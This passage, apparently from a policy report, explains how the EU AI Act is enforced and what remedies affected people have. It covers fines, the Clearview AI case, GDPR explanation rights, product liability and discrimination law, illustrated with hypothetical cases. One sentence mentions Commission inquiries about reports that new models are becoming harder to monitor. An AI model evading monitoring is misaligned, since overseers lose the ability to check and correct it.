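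The Commission has drafted detailed rules for these proceedings, covering access to the file and limitation periods. In the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), Risto Uuk and Eliška Andrš broadly support both but want equal treatment over time limits and better protection for outsiders who give the Commission information. The second request seems important because an engineer who reports that her employer hid bad test results may be easy to identify from the details, even if officials remove her name from the file.

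### Documents for equality bodies

A market surveillance authority may know a lot about product safety but little about discrimination. Article 77 therefore gives document access to public bodies that enforce fundamental-rights law, such as equality bodies and data-protection authorities. Under the original Act, these bodies could request the documents themselves and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. The Omnibus amended the article so that they ask the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer if it does not have them.

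In the benefits case, an equality body could ask for the supplier's test results by group and the office's impact assessment if it needed them for its own work. It is entitled to them in accessible language and a machine-readable format. If the documents are not enough to show whether someone's rights have been infringed, it can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system.

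The new route has advantages for a small equality body, because a company may find it harder to refuse a market surveillance authority and both authorities learn of the problem. But the equality body now depends on an office with other priorities, which must respond "without undue delay" but has no fixed deadline. The recitals in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) confirm that rights bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly. This helps more in some countries than in others, since some equality bodies have strong investigative powers and others have few.

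### How large the fines can be

Article 99 sets maximum fines for three kinds of breach. Steptoe's *What Are the Risks in Case of Non-Compliance* (2024), a law firm's guide, lists them as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3% for breaches of high-risk duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading information. For large companies, the maximum is whichever of the two amounts is higher.

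For small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 employees and meet certain financial thresholds, the maximum fine is the lower figure in each pair. The Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 employees. The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII* shows that the extension covers fines relating to high-risk duties and misleading information, but not prohibited practices.

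| Annual turnover | Type of company | Breach of high-risk duties | Misleading information | Prohibited practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €8 million | Small or medium-sized | €240,000 | €80,000 | €560,000 |
| €120 million | Small mid-cap | €3.6 million | €1.2 million | €35 million |
| €300 million | Large | €15 million | €7.5 million | €35 million |
| €2 billion | Large | €60 million | €20 million | €140 million |

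These are maximum fines, and the authority must consider factors such as the gravity and length of the breach and the number of people affected. Member states can also provide for warnings and other non-monetary measures. They decide how far authorities may fine public bodies, so in some countries a benefits office might breach its duties as a deployer without risking a fine.

The AI Office can add a daily penalty to make a company answer questions, admit inspectors or obey a decision. The limit is 5% of average daily turnover, or about €274,000 a day for a company with an annual turnover of €2 billion. After 219 days at that rate, the penalties would reach €60 million, as much as the largest fine it could face for breaching high-risk duties.

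Whether such sums deter a company depends on its chance of being caught. If the €2 billion company can save €10 million by neglecting its duties, a €60 million fine makes this unprofitable once the chance of paying it exceeds one in six. A supplier with a turnover of €8 million that saves €100,000 by not retraining its software risks a fine of at most €240,000, so the chance would have to exceed 42%, and few authorities are likely to catch that many offenders.

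There is still a case for the lower limits, because a €15 million fine would bankrupt the small supplier and leave dozens of offices with software that nobody maintains. But a small supplier's software can do as much harm as a large company's if the offices that buy it decide millions of claims. The threat of a withdrawal order, which would take away their market, probably matters more to such firms than the fine.

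Fines that the AI Office collects go into the general EU budget. National law determines where other fines go, usually to the state treasury. The cleaners receive nothing in either case. Divided among the thousand people whose payments the first office wrongly stopped, the small supplier's maximum fine would come to €240 each, less than many of them would have lost in three weeks without benefits.

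### Who will do the work

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the deadline. Spain had already created a specialised AI agency in 2023. Denmark passed its law in May 2025 and gave the leading role to its Agency for Digital Government. In September 2025, Italy chose its national cybersecurity agency for market surveillance, while Ireland divided the work among 15 existing bodies. The Irish approach uses people who know each sector, but an advice centre may struggle to find the right body.

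The European Commission gave these delays as one reason for proposing the Omnibus in November 2025. Even a country that has named its authority may not have given it enough inspectors. Member states must report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' money and staff. The next reports are due in August 2027, four months before the duties for Annex III systems begin.

Staff numbers limit how many systems an authority can examine. Suppose a national authority has ten inspectors and each evaluation takes one person three months. The authority can complete 40 evaluations a year. If companies and public bodies in the country use 2,000 high-risk systems, examining each one once would take 50 years. The authority therefore has to choose which systems to examine, and if it relies on complaints, it will mostly examine those whose victims know that software was involved. Evaluating a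 few randomly chosen systems each year would show how much the complaints miss.

No authority can yet have fined anyone for breaching the high-risk duties, but authorities can already act against prohibited practices. Uuk reports that in November 2026 member states shared their experiences of market surveillance and prohibited practices at a meeting of the AI Board, which is made up of their representatives. New York's experience with its hiring law suggests that an authority with enforcement powers may still miss most violations.

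The European action that has attracted most attention concerns general-purpose models, for which the Commission has separate powers. According to Uuk, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what the companies have changed in response. It has also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These requests do not enforce the duties for high-risk systems, and they give rejected job applicants no information about the tools that ranked them.

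The two tasks compete for experts. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 staff in July 2026. That figure does not cover the whole AI Office. The Omnibus requires the AI Office to have adequate resources, subject to the normal budget procedure, so it does not guarantee any particular number of posts. After an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, work on a hiring tool with a high error rate could easily have to wait.

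### Do fines stop a practice? The case of Clearview AI

European data-protection authorities have already tried to stop one AI company with large fines. Clearview AI, an American company, copies photos of faces from the internet without the consent of the people in them and sells access to a face-search tool, mainly to police forces. Four EU countries have fined it under data-protection law:

| Country | Announced | Amount |
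|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France | May 2023 | €5.2 million for failing to show that it had obeyed the first decision |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued |

The fines add up to €95.7 million, excluding the possible Dutch addition. They do not seem to have stopped Clearview from collecting photos. The Italian authority put its database at more than 10 billion images in early 2022, and the Dutch authority put it at more than 30 billion in 2024. France's threatened penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay led only to the further €5.2 million bill. By late 2025, none of the four authorities appeared to have collected its fines. Clearview argues that it has no offices or customers in the EU and that EU data-protection law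 does not apply to it. It called the Dutch decision unlawful and unenforceable.

Clearview is an extreme case, because it has little in Europe for an authority to seize. A supplier that sells software to European benefits offices has contracts and unpaid invoices there, and would lose its customers if it ignored an order. The fines against Clearview are therefore weak evidence of how an ordinary provider would respond. They do show that a higher maximum fine is useless if the authority cannot collect it. Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. A European authority would have the same difficulty collecting those fines.

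The Dutch authority acknowledged that earlier fines had not changed Clearview's conduct and said it would therefore investigate whether the company's directors were personally liable. They could be liable if they knew of the violations and could have stopped them but did not. The authority also warned Dutch organisations that they risked heavy fines if they used Clearview's service. In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, who might then face consequences if they travelled to Europe.

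Regulators have also had some success in arguing that European rules apply to Clearview. The British data-protection regulator fined the company about £7.5 million in 2022, but a tribunal annulled the fine the following year because it considered Clearview's work for foreign police forces outside the regulator's jurisdiction. In October 2025, a higher tribunal largely sided with the regulator and sent the case back. The ruling makes the legal position clearer but does not by itself lead to the deletion of any photos.

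Action against Clearview's users may have achieved more. In February 2021, Sweden's data-protection authority fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, for using the tool unlawfully. The fine was much smaller than those later imposed on Clearview, but the police were within the authority's jurisdiction and could not ignore it. Clearview now says it has no customers in the EU, although the fines may not be the only reason. The AI Act allows a similar approach because authorities can issue orders to deployers as well as providers. If a foreign supplier refused to correct its benefits software, the authority could order the benefits offices to stop using it.

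## Complaints, explanations and human review for affected people

An authority can order benefits offices to stop using faulty software without telling the cleaners whose payments stopped. The AI Act gives affected people the right to complain to a market surveillance authority (Article 85) and to ask the deployer to explain a decision (Article 86). It does not entitle them to have a human reconsider the decision. For that they need other laws, mainly the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

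### Complaints under the AI Act and the GDPR

Anyone with grounds to think that someone has breached the AI Act may complain, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that this includes companies and other organisations, and complainants need no special interest in the case. The volunteer at the advice centre could therefore complain about the benefits software even though it never scored her, as could a trade union or a rival supplier.

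The authority owes complainants very little in return. It must take complaints into account in its market surveillance and handle them under its own procedures. Complaints under the GDPR, which go to a data-protection authority, carry much stronger rights:

| | AI Act, Article 85 | GDPR, Article 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | The person whose data are concerned, or a non-profit acting for her |
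| What the authority must do | Take the complaint into account | Handle it, investigate as far as appropriate and report the outcome |
| Deadline | None | News of progress or the outcome within three months |
| If the authority does nothing | The Act provides no remedy | The complainant can go to court under Article 78 |

Someone whose AI Act complaint is ignored may be able to sue under national administrative law, but she would first have to persuade a judge that Article 85 entitles her to more than having the complaint read. The European Union's Omnibus provides only that the AI Office "may" act on complaints about systems it supervises.

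The EU's Court of Justice strengthened the GDPR right to complain in December 2023, when it held that national courts must fully review a data-protection authority's decision on a complaint, not just check that an official looked at the file. In 2024, it added that an authority does not have to impose a fine or other measure for every breach it finds. A complainant can therefore force the authority to give a reasoned answer, but not to impose a particular penalty.

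The weaker right in the AI Act has some justification. An authority with ten inspectors that had to investigate every complaint might have no time left for systems whose victims never complain. But acknowledging each complaint and reporting its outcome would take far less work than investigating it, and the Act does not require authorities to do even that.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and she must believe that it adversely affects her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then has to give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For instance, the benefits office might have to tell a cleaner that a score of 83 out of 100 stopped her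 payment before anyone had read her file, and that the investigator later relied on a missing wage report.

The right to an explanation covers decisions that a human makes with the help of AI, but it is unclear how much the AI system must have contributed. Recital 171 of the Act refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, and *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the consumer organisation BEUC, repeats the word. The article that creates the right does not contain the word, and the article is the binding text. A bank that treats a credit score as one of five factors could still rely on the recital to refuse an explanation.

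Article 86 does not cover systems for critical infrastructure or products that are high-risk only under Annex I, so a patient whose tumour an AI scanner missed cannot use it. Other EU or national laws can restrict the right, for example to protect a police investigation. The article also applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right.

Article 86 sets no deadline for explaining a decision, and it is missing from the AI Act's main list of provisions that carry fines. That list does include a deployer's duty under Article 26 to tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. A bank could therefore face a large fine for hiding its credit-scoring system, while the penalty for refusing to explain a decision depends on each country's rules. The AI Office can fine breaches that are not on the list, but national authorities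 supervise most deployers. A person who gets no answer can complain under Article 85 or ask a court to enforce the right to an explanation.

The right in Article 86 will probably have no practical effect until December 2027, because no system is legally high-risk before then. Austria's social-affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), told consumers that the right would apply from 2 August 2026, and the amended dates in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* did not formally change this. A bank that keeps using an old credit score might never have to explain it under the AI Act, because of the exemption for older systems.

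Deployers may also be unable to give a useful explanation. In MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation*, the legal scholar Simona Demkova gives the example of an immigration officer who refuses a travel authorisation after a search in an EU database. The officer could say that the system produced a match and that someone checked it by hand. That would probably satisfy Article 86, but neither the traveller nor the officer would know whether the match came from discriminatory profiling, because the system's provider holds that information.

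Demkova proposes reading the Act as requiring deployers to consult the provider when they need to. For public bodies, this follows fairly naturally from their existing duty to give reasons. A private employer could more easily object that Article 86 mentions only the deployer. The Act does require providers to give deployers instructions that help them interpret a system's output, but general instructions may not explain why a particular applicant scored 54.

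### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under Article 15, the person can ask for her data and for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision.

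For a long time, companies could avoid both articles by having one company calculate a score and another make the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case, a lender refused a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, gave the applicant a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The lender could not have explained the score, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

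In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The national court had found that lenders refused applicants with low scores in almost all cases. A credit agency whose scores lenders rely on this heavily must therefore explain them and needs one of the three exceptions to produce them lawfully.

The ruling leaves many decisions outside Article 22 because human decision-makers often have a real say in them. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) gives the example of fraud detection by public bodies, where software selects people and officials then investigate them. According to the paper, Article 86 is likely to be most useful in such cases.

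The benefits software may be different, however, because it stops the payment before any official has looked at the claim. This could easily leave a claimant unable to pay her rent. Article 22 may well apply to the automatic stop even if it does not apply to the investigator's final decision. The office would then need a law that authorises automatic stops and protects claimants, since people who depend on a benefit can hardly give free consent.

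### What counts as an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month mobile contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet suggested that she could not afford it. She asked the agency to explain the assessment, and it invoked trade secrecy.

The Court held that she had a right to know which of her data the agency had used to reach its result, and how. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complicated formula is not enough. The Court suggested that the agency might tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.

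Suppose an agency uses this simple formula and a bank lends to anyone with at least 560 points:

score = 400 + 0.06 × monthly income in euros + 25 × years at current address − 70 × unpaid bills

An applicant earns €2,000 a month, has lived at her address for two years and has one unpaid bill on record. Her score is 400 + 120 + 50 − 70, or 500. The formula alone would mean little to most people. It would be more useful to tell her that without the unpaid bill she would have scored 570 and got the loan, and that with the bill she would have needed an income of €3,000 a month. If the bill belonged to someone else with the same name, she would then know what to correct.

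Trade secrets can still limit what an applicant learns. The Court held that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much to pass on to the applicant. A country cannot let companies refuse every request that touches a trade secret. BEUC argues that this interpretation should also guide Article 86 of the AI Act, which also uses the word "meaningful". That seems sensible, although the Court has not ruled on it.

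An explanation of one decision cannot show how a system treats a group. A cleaner might learn that having three employers raised her fraud score, but not that the software wrongly flags people like her ten times as often as others. To find that out, someone would have to collect and compare explanations from many claimants, or get test results from the supplier.

### Human review

If an automated decision is based on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives the person the right to have a human intervene, to give their view and to contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities say that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome and must consider all the relevant data.

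The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard in April 2023 to Uber, which had deactivated the accounts of several drivers for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their role little more than symbolic and ordered the company to explain the decisions. Uber did not fully comply, and another court later ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

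Even a reviewer with enough time and authority may defer to the software. Doctors who could overrule the American health-risk score corrected little of its racial bias. The right to a review is most useful when a person can point to a specific error, such as a bill that is not hers, and less useful when the problem is a pattern that neither she nor the reviewer can see in a single file.

### Proposals to change the GDPR rights

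In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR through a second Digital Omnibus, separate from the one on AI. Under the proposal, companies could rely on the contract exception for an automated decision even if a human could have made it. At present, an applicant can argue that automation is not "necessary" for a loan contract because bank employees can read applications. The change would largely remove that argument.

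The Commission also wanted to let organisations refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. An employer might then refuse a request from an employee who wants her data to prepare a discrimination case. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that current law lets a patient request her medical records even if she wants them for a lawsuit. According to Muna Turki's November 2026 summary in netzpolitik.org's collection *Digitaler Omnibus*, a study by the European Trade Union Institute predicts that the proposal will weaken employees' data rights.

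Member states have softened parts of the proposal. The digital-rights network EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text dropped the changes to Article 22. The member states' negotiating position, agreed on 21 October 2026, keeps the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The definition matters because people have no right to see or challenge data that fall outside it.

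None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) records that national leaders had asked for agreement by the end of 2026, but Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expects Parliament's position only in February. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments tabled by members of Parliament. The final negotiations could still bring back the change to Article 22.

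### A refused loan, step by step

Suppose the applicant with 500 points asks to borrow €8,000 from a bank in April 2029. The bank rejects her through its website within two minutes. The agency first released its scoring system in 2028, so the exemption for older systems does not apply. She also has rights under the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026.

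| Step | Whom she asks | Time limit | What she can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of refusal | The bank, which must send it unasked | Without delay | The fact that the bank used automated processing, and her right to a human assessment |
| Access request (GDPR, Article 15) | The credit agency and the bank | One month, or three if the request is complex | Her data and an explanation of the score |
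| Correction (GDPR, Article 16) | The credit agency | The same | An accurate record |
| Human review (credit directive and GDPR, Article 22) | The bank | One month, or three, under the GDPR | A new decision, possibly the same one |
| Explanation (AI Act, Article 86) | The bank | None | The score's role in the decision, if other laws have not already given her this |
| Data-protection complaint (GDPR, Article 77) | The data-protection authority | News within three months | An order to answer her or correct her data |
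| AI Act complaint (Article 85) | Normally the financial supervisor, for the bank | None | Perhaps only a file number |
| Lawsuit (GDPR, Article 79) | A court | Depends on the country | A judgment she can enforce |

She should make the access request first, because the response can show her what to dispute. In the best case, she learns of the wrong bill in May, the agency deletes it in June, and a bank employee approves the loan at 570 points in July. If she had started with the AI Act complaint, she could have told the supervisor little except that a computer had rejected her. BEUC similarly recommends that people first ask for an explanation and complain if it suggests a breach. It also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons quickly if they refuse a request.

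If the agency's data are correct, however, she may receive a clear explanation that she needs another €1,000 a month, and the human reviewer may agree. None of these rights entitles her to a loan. If she believes the formula disadvantages women or an ethnic minority, her own file will probably not prove it, and she needs someone who can compare it with other people's files.

### Are the existing remedies effective?

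The AI Act's drafters evidently saw no large gap in existing remedies. The European Commission's *Recital 170* states that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" for people whom AI systems harm. The Commission's original proposal gave individuals neither a right to complain nor a right to an explanation. AlgoSoc suggests that the Commission trusted testing, documentation and human oversight to prevent most harm, and other laws to deal with the rest.

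Critics reply that people cannot use a right against a system they do not know about. A rejected job applicant usually gets an email that does not mention software. BEUC argues that a right to complain is ineffective without information to act on, and Demkova considers Article 85 too weak to make up for a poor explanation. Article 26 partly addresses this criticism by requiring deployers to notify people, but this duty starts as late as the other high-risk duties and has the same exemption for older systems. The notice also helps only if people read it and understand what they can do next.

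Articles 85 and 86 are too new to have produced useful statistics, but the GDPR has applied since 2018. In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey, about four in ten people in the EU had heard of the right to have a say in automated decisions, and fewer than one in ten said they had used it. Some had no reason to use it, and awareness may have grown since. The privacy group noyb calculated from official figures that data-protection authorities imposed a fine in 1.3% of their cases between 2018 and 2023. This figure understates how often complaints succeed, because many complainants only want a company to answer them or correct a mistake.

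The court cases show that existing law can work for a determined person with help. A trade union and a specialised data-rights organisation supported the Uber drivers. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which arose from a phone contract worth €10 a month, the customer won a ruling in 2019 that the agency had failed to explain its assessment properly. She was still trying to enforce it more than five years later.

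The remedies mentioned in Recital 170 exist, but it is much harder to call them effective for someone who has lost three weeks of benefits and has no lawyer. AlgoSoc fairly points out, in favour of Article 86, that people can use it without starting legal proceedings. A short deadline and a clear penalty would have made it much more useful to them.

### Help from equality bodies

Every EU country has at least one equality body, a public institution that helps victims of discrimination. Two directives from 2024, which member states had to implement by 19 June 2026, set minimum standards for these bodies. The bodies must offer victims free information and assistance, and be able to investigate, issue opinions or decisions, and take part in court cases. They can also ask market surveillance authorities for documents about an AI system, which an individual applicant cannot do.

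A Finnish case shows how much an ombudsman can help affected people. In 2015, the lender Svea Ekonomi refused a man credit for an online purchase. Its scoring method gave fewer points to men than to women, and fewer to Finnish speakers than to Swedish speakers. The man could hardly have discovered this from the refusal alone. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to a tribunal, which in 2018 prohibited the practice and threatened the lender with a €100,000 fine if it continued.

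Discrimination law also makes such cases easier to prove. A claimant only has to show facts that suggest discrimination, and the other side must then prove that it did not discriminate. A Black student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam complained that the university's exam-monitoring software had trouble recognising her face. In December 2022, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that she had shown enough to suggest discrimination. The university then produced enough evidence to rebut this, and in October 2023 the institute decided that the university's use of the software had not discriminated against her. Her complaint still forced the university to examine how the software treated her.

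Equality bodies can act only on grounds that the law protects, such as sex, ethnic origin or disability. To help the cleaners, an equality body would therefore need evidence of indirect ethnic discrimination, which is hard to find if the office does not record ethnicity.

### Protection for whistleblowers

The people most likely to notice a pattern of wrong flags work for the supplier or the benefits office. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to them. An engineer who reasonably believes that her company is hiding bad test results can report this internally or go straight to an authority. If the company then dismisses her, it has to prove that it did so for other reasons. The protection also covers former employees and contractors. The directive protects people who go to the press only in certain cases, for instance if an authority has failed to act on an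 earlier report.

The European Commission opened an online channel in November 2025 through which people can report breaches to the AI Office anonymously.

Under the directive, an authority must normally acknowledge a whistleblower's report within seven days and say within three months, or six in justified cases, what it has done or plans to do. An employee of the benefits office who reports the software can therefore expect an answer by a fixed date, but Article 85 sets no deadline for answering a cleaner who complains about the same software.

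## Compensation for individual injury and loss

Complaints, explanations and reviews can correct a decision, but they seldom lead to compensation for harm it has already caused. An injured person usually has to sue or reach a settlement to get compensation. The AI Act gives her no right to damages, so she has to rely on other laws, which treat job loss very differently from physical injuries such as lung damage.

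### What a claimant has to prove

A claimant normally has to prove that she suffered damage, that a product was defective or someone was at fault, and that the defect or fault caused the damage. Fault concerns conduct, such as a supplier's failure to test its software. Even a careful company can sell a defective product, because a defect is a problem with the product itself.

AI rarely makes damage harder to prove, but proving a defect or fault is difficult. Even good AI systems make mistakes, so one missed tumour does not prove that scan-reading software is defective. Fault is hard to establish because the developer, the hospital that chose the settings and the doctor who trusted the result may all have contributed. The European Commission's *Adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence (AI Liability Directive)* (2022) warns that high up-front costs and long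 proceedings may deter victims from claiming.

Even when a fault is known, it can remain uncertain whether it caused a particular injury. Suppose scan-reading software used to miss 8% of tumours, and a faulty update raises this to 26%. Out of 100 patients with tumours, the new version misses 26, but the old version would have missed 8 of those anyway. The chance that the update caused a particular miss is therefore 18 in 26, or 69%. That is enough for a court that requires only that causation be more likely than not, but many European courts require a much higher probability.

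### Software under the new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. Like the old law, it makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were at fault. The old law left it unclear whether software was a product. The new one expressly includes software, even if customers only use it over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software developed outside a business, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

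A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, including some kinds of misuse, and whether it can learn after release. Warnings do not make an unsafe product safe, so a manufacturer cannot escape liability by listing every possible error in the manual. The manufacturer also cannot exclude or cap its liability by contract.

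If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A hospital that only uses the software is not liable under the directive, though it may be liable under national negligence law. If the hospital substantially modifies the software outside the manufacturer's control and puts it back into service, it can become liable as a manufacturer.

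The new rules cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the original wording would have started them a day later. Older products stay under the 1985 law, but software that is substantially modified, even by an update or continuous learning, counts as a new product for liability purposes. A major update in 2027 could therefore bring diagnostic software from 2024 under the new rules.

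Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and many are late. In August 2026, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven more, including France, had taken first steps without publishing a draft. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Some parliaments planned to act in the autumn, so the count has probably improved since.

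These delays matter because a person generally cannot rely on an EU directive against a private company. A patient in a country that has not passed a new law might have to sue under the old one, which her court must interpret in line with the directive as far as it can. She might also be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay, but that would mean a second difficult lawsuit.

### Defects that appear after release

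Under the 1985 law, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after it put the product on the market. The new directive keeps this defence, except for defects caused by software, updates, missing safety updates or substantial modifications within the manufacturer's control. A product stays within that control as long as the manufacturer can send it updates, which for most AI systems is probably as long as they are in use.

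A manufacturer is therefore liable if its update makes scan-reading software worse, or if the software learns something dangerous from new scans. It may also be liable for drift. For example, software that worked well in 2027 might miss many tumours after hospitals buy a new make of scanner. If the software's manufacturer could have supplied an update needed for safety, it cannot defend itself by proving that the software was safe when sold. The directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, but a company that stops supplying them may have to pay for the injuries that follow. If the manufacturer offers the update and the hospital does not install it, the manufacturer has a much better defence.

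Manufacturers can also avoid liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge available. For software, this includes knowledge that becomes available while the product is within the manufacturer's control. A company would therefore struggle to use this defence for a type of error that researchers described in 2028 and that injured a patient in 2029. Member states can restrict the defence, and Finland plans to keep excluding it altogether.

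### A missed tumour

Suppose a hospital scans a woman's lungs in March 2029. The software, first sold in 2027, marks the scan as clear, and a radiologist agrees after a quick look. Fourteen months later, another doctor finds a large tumour. The woman needs major surgery and loses €30,000 in earnings.

The woman sues the manufacturer and submits an expert opinion that the tumour was visible on the first scan. If this makes her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The judge can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees them, and can require the manufacturer to present technical evidence in an understandable form instead of handing over 40,000 pages of test logs.

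The directive's disclosure rule applies to the manufacturer because she is suing it. National law determines whether she can get the hospital's system logs, although data-protection law entitles her to her own medical data.

The directive also helps her through presumptions, which the manufacturer can rebut:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose evidence as required | A defect |
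| The product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of the defect | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

A breach of the AI Act can trigger the second presumption, for example if a system lacks the logging that the Act requires. The woman probably cannot rely on such a breach, because the software went on the market before the Act's duties for medical devices begin in August 2028. But a breach of medical-device law would also trigger the presumption.

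The manufacturer's test results show that an update in late 2028 raised the share of missed tumours from 8% to 26%, which is strong evidence of a defect. The 69% chance that the update caused the miss might not satisfy her country's normal standard of proof, but it should be enough to show that a causal link is "likely". She does not have to explain how the AI works to establish that proof is excessively difficult. The manufacturer can still try to rebut the presumption by running the old version on her scan and showing that it misses the tumour too. It might also argue that earlier treatment would not have spared her the surgery.

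If she wins, the manufacturer must compensate her for all her material losses, including lost earnings and medical costs. National law determines whether she also receives money for pain, and how much. The radiologist's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes her, though the manufacturer may try to recover part of it from others.

An injured person must sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Their right to claim expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to emerge.

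### A rejected job application

Suppose a software tester applies for a job that pays €3,000 a month. A hiring tool gives her a low score because she took two years off to care for a child. The employer's recruiters read only the 50 highest-scoring applications, so no human reads hers.

A job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI hiring tool cannot get compensation for the rejection itself under the Product Liability Directive, even if she can prove how the tool went wrong. The directive compensates only for death, personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. Its recitals state that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so she might have a claim if the rejection caused a serious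 depression, but she would still have to persuade a court that a hiring tool that wrongly rejects applicants lacks "safety".

The same limit excludes most of the harm that Annex III systems are likely to do. People lose loans because of a bank's credit score, and cleaners lose income because of the hypothetical benefits software, but neither system normally injures anyone or damages property. The ambulance software that ranks emergency calls is an exception. No-fault liability therefore suits AI in products much better than AI that makes decisions about people.

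Without such a limit, manufacturers could face unpredictable claims for every financial loss, and an employer that fills one vacancy inevitably rejects all the other applicants. But that is a reason to define wrongful rejection carefully, which the directive leaves to other laws.

### How discrimination law shifts the burden of proof

The applicant's best claim is probably against the employer for indirect sex discrimination, because more women than men take long breaks to care for children. As in the Dutch case about exam software, the burden of proof shifts to the employer once the applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination. The employer can then justify the practice by proving that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The employer need not have intended to discriminate, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dekker* (1990) that a victim of sex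 discrimination in hiring does not have to prove fault.

The first step can still be hard for a single applicant. Suppose the tool passes 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women to the recruiters over a year. If it treated both groups alike, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one year in 100,000. But if the applicant knows only about one vacancy, for which the tool passed 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women, she has almost no evidence that it treated the groups differently.

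An older ruling, *Danfoss* (1989), shows how courts might treat an employer that keeps its figures secret. A Danish company paid men nearly 7% more than women on average, through individual supplements whose criteria the workers could not see. The Court of Justice held that if a pay system is completely opaque, and women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. An opaque hiring tool closely resembles this system, although a claimant would still need the averages.

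In *Meister* (2012), a woman of Russian origin applied twice to a German company for a software developer job. The company rejected her both times without an interview and would not say whether it had hired someone else. The Court held that equality law did not entitle her to this information, but that a national court could consider the company's refusal to disclose any information when deciding whether to presume discrimination. An employer that ignores every question about its hiring tool therefore takes a legal risk, even if it may lawfully refuse to answer some of them.

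The compensation available is often modest. German law has long capped it at three months' pay, or €9,000 in this example, for applicants who would not have got the job even in a fair selection. It has also long given applicants only two months to make a claim, while an employer can take up to three months to answer a complex request for personal data.

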